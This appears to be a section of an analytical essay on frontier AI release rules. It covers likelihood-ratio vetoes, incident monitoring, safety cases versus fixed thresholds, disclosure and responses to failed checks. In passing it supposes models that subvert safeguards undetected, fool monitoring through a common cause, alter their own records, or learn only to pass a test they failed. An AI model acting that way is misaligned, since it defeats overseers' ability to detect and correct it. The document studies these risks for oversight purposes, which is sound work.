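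OpenAI monitors more than the model's written reasoning. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which also examine what the model did with its tools (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). Outsiders should check whether this catches what the tests miss. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess four claims about its models. One is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. If that claim is false, many of the periods in which OpenAI recorded no problems may be very weak evidence that none occurred.

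### Too few releases to check the numbers

Nobody has released enough frontier models to measure how often such a rule fails. Suppose a developer releases 30 models and none is unfit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no failures (0.9³⁰), so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer can't rule out a rate just under 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, as the general-access standard requires, the developer would need about 1,500 releases without a failure, and by then the early models would have little in common with the later ones.

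This objection is correct, so the odds are reasoned beliefs and not measurements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that some doubt will remain in any such argument. It applies Assurance 2.0, a method that assigns a probability to each part of an argument and calculates how much confidence the parts justify in the conclusion. This makes it easier to see which belief a decision depends on, but the beliefs may still be wrong.

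A developer can measure some of the inputs. It could train 30 models to be unfit and see how many pass a test. If none do, the pass rate for such models is probably below 10%. If the test also passes 90% of fit models, the developer shouldn't credit a pass with a likelihood ratio above about 9. Even 9 may be too high, because models made unfit on purpose may be easier to catch than those that became unfit by accident.

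### Unseen harms and unlisted hazards

A quiet period is weak evidence of safety if incidents go unreported. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested that claim yet. If it is right, counting only the well-known incidents would make the record look far better than it was.

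Suppose that monitoring detects only a fifth of the incidents assumed above. An unfit model then causes a visible incident in 10% of periods and a fit one in 0.4%, so a quiet period multiplies the odds that the model is fit by only 1.11. General access takes 16 quiet periods instead of three if errors are independent, and 35 instead of six if they share the common cause. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary and fragmented, so a developer should estimate how many incidents its monitoring misses before counting any period as quiet.

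A veto also can't stop a hazard that is missing from the list. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up slowly or are hard to measure therefore tend to stay off the list. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and classed the undermining of safeguards as a research topic. Yet four months earlier, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) had proposed a list of dangerous abilities that included persuasion.

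If there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious hazard that nobody listed, passing every listed test can't raise the odds that the model is fit for release above 99 to 1. Further tests of the listed hazards don't change that limit, but open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave can, and so can staged release, since an incident may come from any hazard. The developer should therefore allow an exception to the rule when a model needs to be held back for an unlisted hazard, and then add that hazard to the list.

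### The price of strict vetoes

Strict rules delay fit models as well as unfit ones. The table shows how many of the 1,000 invented models, 800 of which are fit for release, would reach general access on their first attempt if the developer required three passes and the number of quiet periods shown.

| Case | Quiet periods | Fit models released | Unfit models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3 | 549 | 0.7 |
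| Common cause, monitoring works | 6 | 517 | 0.6 |
| Common cause also fools the monitoring | 6 | 517 | 35 |

Around a third of the fit models fail a test or have an incident on the way. Some can come back after further testing, so the usual loss is a delay rather than the model's whole value. Delays still matter, for example to patients if the model would have sped up medical research. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow its releases.

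A developer that adopts strict vetoes alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). This is a good argument for applying the rule to the whole industry but a weaker one for lowering standards, because the damage from an unfit model doesn't depend on how many competitors its maker has.

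The last row of the table is the most worrying. The developer waits just as long as in the row above and loses just as many fit models, but releases over 50 times as many unfit ones. Waiting helps only if the monitoring can detect what the tests missed.

### Safety cases or thresholds fixed in advance

Some specialists would object to basing the decision mainly on numbers. They would have the developer make a safety case from all the evidence on file and have reviewers judge the argument. Others want thresholds that everyone has agreed on before the results come in.

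In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend safety cases as engineers in other industries use them. Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation in 1965. The authors argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. They criticise AI researchers for arguing that a model is safe because nobody found a problem just before release. A proper safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They also oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, since each one should fit the system and its setting.

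Feakins and colleagues concede that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. They report that the AI researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start. Ziosi and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that safety cases were designed for mature technology and may create false confidence when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or unknown.

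OpenAI has begun to use safety cases and calls them "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

The argument for fixed thresholds is that companies have an incentive to release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, see thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with safety margins, because companies that profit from a release should not be the only judges of what is safe enough. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including deception, discrimination and economic disruption, though they concede that meaningful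 thresholds are hard to measure.

Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2024, while calling his proposed thresholds educated guesses. He reasoned that companies were not waiting for a full analysis before building more powerful models, so they should not wait for one before committing to precautions. But guesses go out of date, and by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching thresholds that largely dated from 2023 (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

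Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would give thresholds legal force and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Amodei accepts that no safeguards can reduce the risk to zero. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from his company Anthropic, calls for a government power to block dangerous models but warns against making that power too broad or heavy-handed.

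A safety case and a threshold can work together: the threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, and the safety case is the argument that a model stays below it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition of the safety case along these lines, in which a regulator sets the maximum. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template in which the developer declares in advance how it will combine the results and checks whether the evidence is correlated. Amodei's checkpoints similarly call for evidence of specific safety properties (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

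The layered rule follows this pattern. The hazards and required odds are fixed thresholds, and the developer needs something like a safety case to defend the starting odds, the likelihood ratios and any claim that the tests are independent.

The two sides still disagree about evidence that nobody anticipated. Reviewers of a safety case can consider it, while a fixed threshold leaves it out. Studies of hiring and bail suggest that people often misjudge when to overrule a formula. But those studies covered many similar decisions with known outcomes, whereas releases of AI models are few and varied. A reasonable compromise is to make it easier to block a release on unexpected evidence than to approve one.

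### What to publish

Before testing starts, the developer should publish the list of hazards, the required odds for each stage, the allowed exceptions and the names of the people who can invoke them. It should also publish the starting odds, the likelihood ratio it will assign to each test and its reasons for treating any tests as independent. Dangerous test questions can stay private if an independent body inspects them.

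After the decision, it should publish the odds reached on each hazard, the number of attempts, every exception with its written reasons, and the amount of use and number of incidents at each stage. An outsider could then repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For example, someone who doubts that the tests are independent could replace 108 with 14.5 and see that the model didn't qualify for limited access.

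Publication alone doesn't prevent selective reporting. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that any required format would be hard for an unwilling company to game (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough.

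OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a partial answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how removals affect its conclusions. But assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and assessors cannot read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For the layered rule, assessors would most need the full incident log, because missing incidents would make a bad period look quiet.

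### After a failed check

The response to a failed check should be decided before the check begins, so that nobody has to negotiate it under pressure. At OpenAI, Help Net Security reports, when a monitoring alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

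For a release, the equivalent default is to move the model back to the widest stage its new odds support. The developer should then preserve the records before anyone, including the model, can change them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' activity in a form nobody can edit.

Next, the developer has to find out whether the model or the test is at fault. If the test is faulty, earlier passes on it are suspect too, and the developer should recalculate the odds for models already in use. The developer should not discard a test just because a promising model failed it. Someone who doesn't benefit from the release should confirm the fault.

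If the model is at fault and the developer changes it, the result is a new candidate. It must take every test again, and its count of quiet periods starts from zero. At least one test should be new to it, in case the change only trained it to pass the check it had failed. If many versions failed before one succeeded, the starting odds of 4 to 1 were probably too generous.
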